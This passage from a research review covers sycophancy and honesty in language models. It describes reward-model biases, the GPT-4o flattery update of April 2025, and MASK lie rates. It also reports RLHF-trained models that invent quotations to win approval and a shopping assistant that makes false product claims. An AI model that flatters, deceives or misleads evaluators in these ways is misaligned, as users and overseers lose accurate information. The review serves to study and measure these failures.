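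For the version of the paper published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added an experiment with 801 participants and told some of them that the reply came from another person. The effects of agreement persisted whether participants thought the advice came from a human or an AI. Agreement also changed participants' views of their own behaviour more when they thought the adviser was objective.

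These experiments compared agreement with disapproval, not with neutral advice. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so a chatbot that condemned everyone would sometimes have been wrong. A participant who rated it poorly may have judged it accurately. The imagined conflicts partly avoid this problem because the disagreeing reply matched the community's verdict. But participants did not know the verdict, and the agreeing reply may have persuaded them. They could then have rated that reply highly because it seemed correct, because it was pleasant, or both.

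### A limit to the demand for agreement

More agreement does not always produce better ratings. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decision tasks each from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting the stock market and sharing a sum with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an ordinary AI model, with a version instructed to be more sycophantic, or not at all, before making their final choice.

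The ordinary model was already sycophantic by the researchers' measure. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the person's initial leaning than one that didn't, compared with 59 points for the more sycophantic version. Even so, talking to the ordinary model moved people away from their initial leanings. The difference between the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. In tasks with a correct answer, accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations.

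Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% predicted that the AI would push people further in the direction they already favoured. Instead, it moved people away from their initial leanings, probably because the model's useful information outweighed its bias. The more sycophantic version reduced this movement but still did not make choices significantly more extreme than having no chat at all.

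Participants rated the more sycophantic version as less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, although the evidence for this was weaker (p < .10). These results are evidence against the idea that people enjoy agreement and want as much of it as possible.

Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable AI with a disapproving one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared an agreeable AI with an even more agreeable one, so their results do not contradict each other. People may like some validation and then tire of it, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already provide about as much as users want. The topic probably matters too. Someone choosing an investment can gain from an argument against her first idea, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may mainly want reassurance.

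### Using people to check automated scores

Researchers often use a language model to score sycophancy because people cannot read tens of thousands of answers. They then need people to check the scores. For *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) collected 57,000 responses from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, some through the public websites and the rest through the programming interfaces that researchers usually use. GPT-4o scored the longer responses for whether they validated the user, softened criticism or accepted the user's description of the situation.

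Two people independently scored a sample of the same responses with the same rubrics. They saw the user's message and the response but not which model produced it or how the researchers accessed that model, so a model's reputation could not influence them. Klem and Peters measured agreement between the two people and between each person and GPT-4o. They also compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those on which the two people agreed.

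One of their measures, Cohen's kappa, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two annotators each mark 90% of responses as validating. They would agree on 82% even if they assigned the marks at random. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only (.90 − .82) / (1 − .82), or about .44. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that their automated grader matched the majority verdict of three people on 275 of 299 answers, or 92%. This figure is not corrected for chance agreement, and the three people were authors on the paper who had discussed the cases on which they first disagreed.

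Unlike ordinary raters, people who apply the same rubric as GPT-4o record whether an answer validates the user, not whether they like it, and they are not the ones it validates. Their agreement with GPT-4o can show that it applies the rubric as people would, but not that the rubric measures sycophancy, since everyone uses the same one. This matters because Klem and Peters cite two tests of sycophancy that ranked the same models in opposite orders, with Gemini the most sycophantic on one and the least on the other.

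In one test of sycophancy, each model was given two accounts of the same conflict, one from each side, and asked whether the writer was at fault. The test needs no judge, because a model that clears both writers has contradicted itself. DeepSeek did this for 82.3% of conflicts through its API and 43% on its website. On most of the study's other measures, the websites were more sycophantic than the APIs, so raters who see API answers may be judging something different from what the public sees.

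### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It gave a short explanation in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and a fuller one a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

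In the first account, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. In the second, it identified a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and it doesn't show how much the thumbs ratings contributed.

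OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting results. Offline tests, which run a model on prepared questions, generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy. The checks did not include a test for it. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

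OpenAI's trials with users relied partly on thumbs ratings and on preferences between answers, so they rewarded the same agreeableness that the new training signal probably encouraged. The users' approval was therefore not an independent check on the training. The expert testers supplied different evidence, so their vague unease deserved more weight than the number of testers alone would justify.

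OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to stop a release, even when user trials went well. In its first account, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities.

Letting users ask for a blunt model could reduce sycophancy, but other kinds of personalization may increase it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a description of the user directly before a question, undeserved agreement rose by an average of about 7 percentage points across 14 models.

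### White lies and tact

A white lie is a false statement meant to spare someone's feelings. It is the clearest case in which honesty and appropriateness conflict, because the speaker may have a good reason to say what she does not believe.

Suppose a woman shows a chatbot a poem she will read at her father's funeral in an hour and asks whether it is good. The chatbot, to the extent that it has beliefs, believes the poem is clumsy.

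| Reply | Honesty | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| "It's beautiful." | Not honest | Kind, and criticism would come too late to help |
| "The rhymes are clumsy." | Honest | Hurtful, with little benefit |
| "The verse about his garden shows how well you knew him." | Honest, if the model believes it | Kind, but does not quite answer her question |

The third reply meets the formal definition of honesty because the model states only what it believes. But the reply might still lead her to think the model admires the poem, and the broader standard that Evans and colleagues describe rules out misleading people with true statements. Raters therefore need to know whether an honesty question covers what an answer leaves out.

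A researcher could test whether raters separate honesty from appropriateness by changing this case so that the poem is for a competition next month, which makes criticism much more useful. Raters who separate the two should give "It's beautiful" a lower overall rating but the same honesty rating, because the model's belief and reply haven't changed. People may find this hard, as the mixed verdicts on the care robot's comforting lie suggested.

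Developers have good reason to give weight to users' preference for tact. The woman has to live with the reply, and whether she wants criticism an hour before the funeral is largely up to her. A developer who dismissed her preference as a bias would be substituting its own judgment for hers about how she should be treated. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise do not consider a model sycophantic when it respects a genuine preference or acknowledges an experience that warrants acknowledgment.

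Tact can also be compatible with accuracy. The ordinary model in the decision experiment was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks, yet it improved people's answers on the tasks that had a correct answer.

In Cheng's first experiment, half the replies had a neutral tone and half sounded like a close friend. With the neutral tone, agreement raised moral trust by 0.61 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The estimated effect was 0.63 points smaller with the friendly tone, so a friendly reply seems to have earned about as much moral trust whether it agreed or disagreed with people. The estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 0.10 to 1.16 points), and Cheng and colleagues report no similar reduction for ratings of quality. The friendly tone did not change people's views of who was right, so a model could be gentle without endorsing their behaviour.

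The case is weaker when comforting the user harms someone else. A person who hears that she was right to exclude a friend may feel better and never apologize, and the friend doesn't get to rate the response. The case is also weaker when users don't know that they are receiving tact instead of an assessment. Some of Cheng's participants praised the agreeing AI for being free from bias, so their high ratings cannot count as informed consent to flattery.

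Developers may also find it harder to separate tone from content in training than researchers do when writing replies for an experiment. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* tests warm and original models on the same questions, with and without a mistaken belief in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is Koror". An error that appears only when the belief is present suggests sycophancy, while one that appears both times is an ordinary mistake. As the title indicates, training for warmth can increase both kinds of error. Raters who reward a gentle tone may therefore help produce a model that agrees with false claims, even if they would have marked those claims as wrong.

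## What happens when models are trained on these ratings

Training can turn a small bias in ratings into something a model does almost every time. If 60% of raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged right one, the trained model may give the wrong answer far more than 60% of the time, because training reinforces whichever answer scores higher. The experiments in this section all used language models or reward models, but none trained a model on honesty ratings, so any conclusion about the effect of doing so is an inference.

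### From a majority to a habit

Most reward models learn from choices through the Bradley-Terry model, the formula given earlier for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, write out the usual training goal, which is to minimize the average of

−ln σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

If many raters compare the same two answers and a share p of them choose A, this average is smallest when

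r_A − r_B = ln(p / (1 − p)).

If 60% of raters prefer the answer "It's Koror" to "I think it's Ngerulmud, but I'm not sure", the reward gap between the two answers is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

In the next step, developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because a model that only chased high scores could end up writing strange text that the reward model happens to like. The training then tries to maximize

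average reward − β × average of ln(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the trained model's probability, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities, is

π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

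new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

With a penalty weight of 0.1, the odds of "It's Koror" over the hedged right answer rise by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. The table applies the formula to a model that starts out giving "It's Koror" 20% of the time when it gives one of these two answers.

| Penalty weight | Factor by which the odds rise | Chance of "It's Koror" after training |
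|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 3,325 | 99.9% |

The size of the majority matters just as much. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a 55% majority would raise the odds of the answer it prefers about 7-fold, and a 51% majority only 1.5-fold. If 60% of raters had instead chosen the hedged right answer, its odds would have risen 58-fold.

The example assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' 60% exactly and that training reaches the best policy. In practice, developers stop earlier, and the algorithm can only reinforce answers that the model produces during training. The example also leaves out other answers. If the reward model scored "It's Ngerulmud" 1 higher than "It's Koror", training would multiply the odds of the first answer over the second by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the error would almost disappear.

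Now suppose the reward model scores both names equally and penalizes only the hedge. Training would make the model drop its hedges without changing the odds between the two names, so it would be right about Palau as often as before but sound sure every time. It would drop its hedges on other questions too only if the reward model penalized hedges in general, which researchers can test.

### What reward models favour

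Reward models do not reproduce raters' choices exactly. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an older public reward model trained partly on Anthropic's preference data. In 26% of pairs from those data, the model gave the higher score to the answer the person had rejected. It also rewarded eloquence and a positive tone. But an earlier version, trained only on other data, had rewarded eloquence more (by 1.40 points, compared with 0.81), so training on people's choices did not always strengthen a superficial preference.

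Some of the disagreements may come from poor human judgments. GPT-4 Turbo's choice matched the person's in 34% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model disagreed with the person, compared with 86% of the pairs where both versions agreed.

Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models favour stated confidence. They used RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing reward models, and added a random confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9", to the end of each answer. Reward models consistently favoured a copy of an answer with a score from 7 to 10 over a copy of the same answer with a score from 0 to 3, whether it was the better or the worse answer in its pair.

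Preference datasets generally lack confidence scores of this kind, so raters probably did not teach the reward models this preference directly. The models may have extended a preference for confident wording to these scores.

Chatbots trained on preferences tend to be overconfident. Leng and colleagues asked two models to rate their confidence in answers to commonsense questions from 0 to 10, before and after preference training. The ratings were spread out before training but clustered near the top afterwards. In further experiments on six sets of questions, ordinary RLHF generally improved accuracy but worsened calibration, so a developer who measured only accuracy would have missed the overconfidence.

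Leng and colleagues also tried to correct the bias. In one method, they trained the reward model to favour high confidence in answers people had chosen and low confidence in answers people had rejected. For one model, this reduced calibration error on school mathematics problems by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points. Because the method uses people's choices as a substitute for the truth, it would reward confidence in "It's Koror" if most raters chose that answer.

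Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested ordinary hedges on five reward models, including the leader on a public ranking. They took questions with known answers and wrote each answer in two forms, such as "The answer is Ngerulmud" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is Ngerulmud". By their standard, a reward model that can answer the question should rank the four possible replies in this order:

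1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

On three of the four question sets, all five reward models favoured direct wrong answers over hedged wrong ones. On the other set, four of them did, but a model from the Allen Institute for AI favoured the hedged version 62.6% of the time. Hedging a right answer also reduced how often the reward models chose it over a wrong one, by an average of 22.6 percentage points.

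| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the right answer has a hedge | Same loss after correction | Favoured a user's wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | −3.6 points | 63% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | −1.5 points | 43% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 1.8 points | 24% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 0.5 points | 58% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 0.8 points | 31% |

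The OpenAssistant model's small loss in accuracy is not very reassuring, because the model had little accuracy to lose. Its figures imply that it chose the right answer only about half the time even without a hedge.

The penalty also seems to depend more on the hedge than on how hard the question is. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the Skywork Llama model favoured the direct version of the right answer 99.7% of the time when it could identify that answer and 98.6% of the time when it could not. A chatbot trained with this reward model would be rewarded for dropping its hedges on the questions where they are most useful.

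For the correction, Fein and colleagues compared the reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct answers. They treated the average difference as a direction p and removed that direction from the activity h before the model calculated its score:

h_new = h − (p · h) p.

This removed nearly all of the penalty, and average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The same method did not work for sycophancy. The researchers could not reduce the reward model's agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with right ones or causing other problems. The last column covers only questions that the reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion.

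Corrections for bias can also go too far. Developers had trained the four newer models not to favour long answers, and these models tended to penalize them instead. The Allen Institute's model chose right answers to mathematics problems over wrong ones 81.2% of the time when they were concise but only 56.2% when they were long.

Human raters are also somewhat less likely to choose hedged answers, but Fein and colleagues did not measure how much of the reward models' bias comes from raters. They did not train chatbots with these reward models, so the effect on a chatbot's wording is an inference.

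### Approval without correctness

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured human judgments before and after training. In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers knew which answers were right and could test the programs.

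The researchers trained question-answering models with two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of answers to similar questions and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests of their own.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. In all three experiments, training raised approval but barely changed correctness.

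| Training | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specialized reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in problem difficulty cannot explain the change. After training with the specialized reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They also put in no less effort. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540).

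The trained models supported wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and made fewer of the contradictions that had revealed the original models' errors. Their wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model gave more correct answers and misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the faulty reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning itself.

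### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that a serious problem in the code for the question-answering experiments cut each passage to a small fraction of its length during training. They estimate that 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

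They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model and a newer language model (Llama 3.1), gave both models the full passages, and had the language model reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer language model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell during training. Full passages therefore seem to explain most of the improvement.

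Wen's team defends both choices in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They point out that popular training software often shortens inputs, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. Chandna and colleagues object that the original paper mentions neither choice.

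The critique greatly weakens the question-answering results as evidence about well-run training. It does not show that training left human evaluators better at spotting errors, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluation. They tested only one of the three experiments. In the programming experiment, the software cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. They accept that training on ratings creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o update may be an example.

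The original results still show that a model can learn to write better arguments for its guesses when neither it nor the reward model has the facts needed to choose the right answer. Human raters who judge an unfamiliar subject without sources are in a similar position to that reward model.

### A shopping assistant with private information

A model may also have the relevant information but state something else. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Machine Bullshit*, using an imaginary online shop. A customer wants a product with a particular feature but can see only the prices. The shopping assistant has a private record of the cheapest product, which may list the feature as present, list it as absent or have no entry for it. The researchers compared a small language model, Llama 3 8B, before and after RLHF aimed at immediate user satisfaction.

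| Assistant's information | Claimed the product had the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The odds of a false or unsupported claim rose about 21-fold when the assistant had no information and 16-fold when it knew that the feature was missing. If the penalty weight were 0.1, a 21-fold rise would require a reward gap of only 0.30, which corresponds to about 58% of raters preferring the reassuring claim. The real penalty weight may have been different, but the calculation shows that such a large change does not require a strong preference among raters.

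Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model believed by asking it multiple-choice questions and recording the probability it gave to each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

1 − |correlation between belief and claim|.

A score near 0 means that the claims depend closely on the beliefs, and a score near 1 means that they hardly depend on them. A liar who always claims the opposite of what she believes would also score near 0, so the index measures indifference to the truth rather than dishonesty in general.

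The index rose by 0.285 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, not confused about them. In the terms used here, honesty fell much more than knowledge did. Satisfaction ratings rose, and more than 80% of answers received the top score after training.

The researchers also looked for paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. A rater who checked each sentence for truth would miss it. After training, paltering became more common and more strongly associated with poor purchases (a coefficient of −0.89, compared with −0.49 before).

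The shop setting makes deception unusually tempting, because the customer hopes to hear about a good product at the lowest price. On a broader set of 2,400 requests to AI assistants, paltering and three other kinds of misleading language each rose by only about 8 to 10 percentage points. A language model identified the misleading language, and people given the same task hardly agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The figures for false claims about products are more reliable, because Liang and colleagues knew what information the assistant had.

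### When training on ratings makes models more truthful

After training that included human ratings, InstructGPT was more truthful than GPT-3, both on the TruthfulQA questions and in tasks based on a supplied text, as described earlier. InstructGPT also learned from example answers written by people, so the gains do not all come from the ratings. GPT-3 was also easy to improve on. Its developers had trained it to continue text, so it could repeat a misconception simply because people often write it. The ratings could still have helped with tasks such as summarization, because raters could compare a summary with the original text and had a good chance of noticing invented details and ranking those answers lower.

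The gains count against the strongest criticism of RLHF. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that preference training rewards the impression of reliability and gives truth no weight. The paper offers a philosophical argument rather than new data, and its claim is too strong. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in Anthropic's data were more likely to choose an answer if it was truthful. A more plausible claim is that training rewards truth only as far as raters, and the reward model that imitates them, can recognize it.

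Whether training helps therefore depends on what the raters can check and what the model has learned.

| | Model has the information | Model lacks the information |
|---|---|---|
| **Raters or reward model can check** | Accuracy should rise, as it did with full passages | Admitting ignorance can win, if errors cost enough |
| **Raters or reward model cannot check** | Claims may depart from the information, as in the shop | Guesses may gain convincing but invented support, as with shortened passages |

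Even raters who check every fact can train a model to bluff. Suppose 90% of them prefer a flat right answer to "I don't know", which gives a reward gap of ln(9), or about 2.20. Suppose also that 60% prefer "I don't know" to a flat wrong answer, a gap of 0.41. If a model has a probability p of being right, its average gain from answering flatly instead of admitting ignorance is

2.20p − 0.41(1 − p).

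This is positive whenever p is above about 16%. The model that gave Ngerulmud only a 40% chance would therefore learn to name it without hedging, even though the raters never mistook a false answer for a true one. At 40%, "I don't know" would earn more only if over 81% of raters preferred it to a wrong answer.

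## Measuring honesty and knowledge by other means

Developers can improve on preference ratings by asking people narrower questions or by testing models without asking for an overall impression. The benchmarks and training methods in this section used language models, but the suggestions for human raters are partly inferences from experiments described earlier.

### Checking one claim at a time

In claim-level checking, raters split an answer into separate statements and look each one up. Suppose a model writes, "Palau's capital is Ngerulmud, which replaced Koror in 1996 and has no permanent residents." A rater who judges the whole answer might give it 4 out of 5, but checking each claim would show the developer that only the date is wrong.

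If one person rewrites the claims in plain words and another checks them, the checker never sees the original tone or layout, so a confident style cannot influence the verdict.

Telling raters to look things up is not enough, since Hosking's workers were told to and still missed many of the factual errors that the authors found. Requiring a link or quotation for every verdict would show whether raters had looked. People seem to benefit from having something definite to check. In the puzzle experiment by Poelitz and colleagues, when people got a precise description of the chosen piece, they accepted fewer wrong choices without rejecting more right ones.

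Claim-level checking depends on good sources. For example, an encyclopedia printed before 2006 would list Koror, now outdated, as the capital of Palau. Checking individual claims also misses answers that mislead by omission. Because it measures only truth, it scores a sincere mistake and a deliberate lie the same.

### Choosing raters and checking their work

Developers can choose different raters for different qualities, as Coyne recommends. This also prevents one person's general impression from affecting every score. Similarly, scoring each quality in a separate request reduced this halo effect in Sunkavalli's language models.

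Separate scores can also preserve more information. Sprejer and colleagues found that the average score from ten specialized judges explained about 50% of the variation in overall scores, compared with 35% for the best single judge. A trained combination of the ten scores explained 58%. That figure rose to about 70% when they predicted the average score of all 14 simulated characters instead of the score of one chosen at random, so disagreement between the characters accounted for some of the unexplained variation. Language models gave all of these scores, so the gains may differ with human raters.

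Raters also need the "cannot tell" option described earlier. To test whether they use it properly, researchers could include some flat answers that give no evidence of the model's confidence. A rater who confidently scored these for honesty would be guessing. Some raters might choose "cannot tell" to avoid work, so the test should also include answers they can judge.

Seeded answers are answers that researchers already know to be true or false and mix in with the rest. They show how often raters catch an error and how often they wrongly mark a true claim as false (a false alarm). Researchers can then correct the raw results:

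estimated error rate = (share marked false − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The invented example below uses separate seeded answers for hedged and flat statements, because raters may be worse at spotting errors in one kind.

| | Model that hedges | Model that states everything flatly |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded false claims that raters caught | 80% | 50% |
| Seeded true claims that raters marked false | 10% | 5% |
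| Model's own claims that raters marked false | 24% | 14% |
| Estimated error rate | 20% | 20% |

The two models are equally accurate, but the flat model appears much more accurate. The correction works only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the model's own. If they are easier to spot, the detection rate will be too high and the estimated error rate too low.

### A validation experiment with eight versions

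Before relying on a truth scale, researchers can test whether anything besides truth affects its ratings. They would vary truth, confident wording and appropriateness independently, at two levels each, for a total of eight versions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for the capital of Palau. In half the versions of the conversation, she is practising for a quiz, so answering is appropriate. In the other half, she is competing in a quiz that bans outside help, so any answer would help her cheat. The chatbot names either Ngerulmud or Koror, and either states it flatly or adds "I think" and "but I'm not sure". Each rater reads one version and an up-to-date encyclopedia entry, then says whether the capital named is correct.

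The table gives invented percentages of raters who say that it is. The valid scale allows for a few slips.

| Capital named | Wording | Situation | Valid scale | Confounded scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngerulmud | Flat | Practice | 95% | 95% |
| Ngerulmud | Flat | Contest | 95% | 80% |
| Ngerulmud | Hedged | Practice | 95% | 75% |
| Ngerulmud | Hedged | Contest | 95% | 60% |
| Koror | Flat | Practice | 5% | 45% |
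| Koror | Flat | Contest | 5% | 30% |
| Koror | Hedged | Practice | 5% | 25% |
| Koror | Hedged | Contest | 5% | 10% |

Researchers find the effect of wording by subtracting the average score of the four hedged versions from that of the four flat ones. On the valid scale, the effect is 0 points for wording, 0 for appropriateness and 90 for truth. On the confounded scale, it is 20 points for wording, 15 for appropriateness and 50 for truth.

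A simpler experiment that compared only the first row with the last could miss the problem, because the difference would be 85 points on the confounded scale and 90 on the valid one. Any test in which the true answers are also the confident and appropriate ones has this weakness.

With 200 raters for each version, the 95% margin of error for each effect would be about 2 points on the valid scale and 4 on the confounded one. Researchers would need to repeat the test with other questions in case the one about Palau is unusual. They should also compare individual rows, because confident wording might affect judgments of false answers but not of true ones.

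Raters need the encyclopedia entry because, without it, marking down a hedge could be reasonable and would not show that the scale was faulty.

An honesty scale would need a fourth factor, evidence of how confident the model was, which would bring the number of versions to sixteen. If the scale were valid, this evidence would change the scores of unhedged answers by the same amount whichever capital the model named.

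### How MASK compares statements with beliefs

The MASK benchmark replaces the rater's impression of honesty with a comparison between two sets of answers from the same model. Each of its 1,500 examples is based on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5% (it was 11.4%). Ren and colleagues test a model in four steps:

1. They give the model a pressure prompt, which describes a situation where a false statement would serve some other goal, and record its statement.
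2. Without the pressure, they ask the model about the same proposition three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they also ask two indirect questions. If the replies are consistent, they count as the model's belief.
3. A second language model reads each reply and records which answer it gives, if any. "Some people say" does not count as an answer, but "all scientific evidence indicates" does.
4. A program compares the statement with the belief to score honesty, and the belief with the facts to score accuracy.

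Suppose a hotel in Koror instructs its chatbot to advertise it as the best hotel in Palau's capital. The possible results would be:

| Belief without pressure | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ngerulmud | "Koror is the capital" | Lie | Accurate |
| Koror | "Koror is the capital" | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Koror | "Ngerulmud is the capital" | Lie | Inaccurate |
| Ngerulmud | "Palau has many fine towns" | Evasive, not a lie | Accurate |
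| Inconsistent replies | "Koror is the capital" | No belief, not a lie | Not scored as right or wrong |

The third case is unlikely here, but it shows that a true statement can count as a lie. Many of Kneer's participants made the same judgment about the robot receptionist.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure prompt. Some concern widely known facts, and others supply a private fact that the model has an incentive to hide. The rest ask the model to repeat an earlier falsehood, invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. When the prompt supplies the fact, evaluators don't need to ask what the model believes.

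The models that Ren and colleagues tested often lied under pressure. Grok 2 lied in 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of examples, because models also often evaded the question or had no consistent belief.

The researchers checked the automatic scoring against 150 examples they labelled by hand, and the two agreed 86.4% of the time. That agreement is high enough to distinguish Grok 2 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not to rank models that differ by a point or two. They also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether its earlier statement had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's classification in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest.

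Some of the prompts may measure obedience as well as honesty. A model that writes a false press statement at a user's request is not deceiving the user, although the user may deceive others with it. Someone could reasonably call this inappropriate help rather than a lie. Ren and colleagues built the intent to mislead into their examples but did not check for it in each answer.

### Accurate models that lie

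Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used MASK to test 18 models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning. With reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.46% for accuracy and 68.99% for honesty. The gap between these scores means little by itself, because they measure different things and high scores may be harder to get on one than the other, so comparing models is more informative.

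| Model | Accuracy | Honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 86.46% | 68.99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without reasoning | 80.36% | 74.24% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, without reasoning | 85.41% | 93.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.46% | 48.71% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 50.12% | 60.09% |

Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash were almost equally accurate but differed by 45 points in honesty. Qwen 2.5 7B was far less accurate than Gemini but more honest. Across all 21 pairs of scores the laboratory published, the rank correlation between accuracy and honesty is only about .20. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so these scores do not describe current ones, but they are good evidence that MASK's accuracy and honesty scores measure different things.

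Shanghai AI Lab's honesty scores are not directly comparable with those of Ren and colleagues, because the lab leaves out evasive answers. Suppose a model is honest in 30 examples, lies in 30 and evades the question in 40. Ren and colleagues would give it an honesty score of 70%, because it did not lie in 70 of the 100. The lab would give it 50%, because it was honest in 30 of the 60 examples where it did not evade the question.

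Researchers also use "honesty" to mean recognizing the limits of one's knowledge and expressing calibrated confidence, as Ni, Bi and colleagues define it in *Annotation-Efficient Honesty Alignment via Confidence Elicitation and Calibration*. By that definition, a model that is 40% sure and replies "It's Ngerulmud" is dishonest, though MASK would probably not count the reply as a lie.

### Scoring rules that reward "I don't know"

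Most tests of knowledge give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth gave partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented facts. They argue that developers who compete on these benchmarks train their models to bluff.

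Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question's instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The model should therefore answer when its confidence is above the threshold and otherwise say that it does not know.

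With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper lists the penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If a model assigns Ngerulmud a 40% chance of being correct, the expected score for naming it is 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, so the model should answer "I don't know". With ordinary marking, the expected score for guessing would be 0.4.

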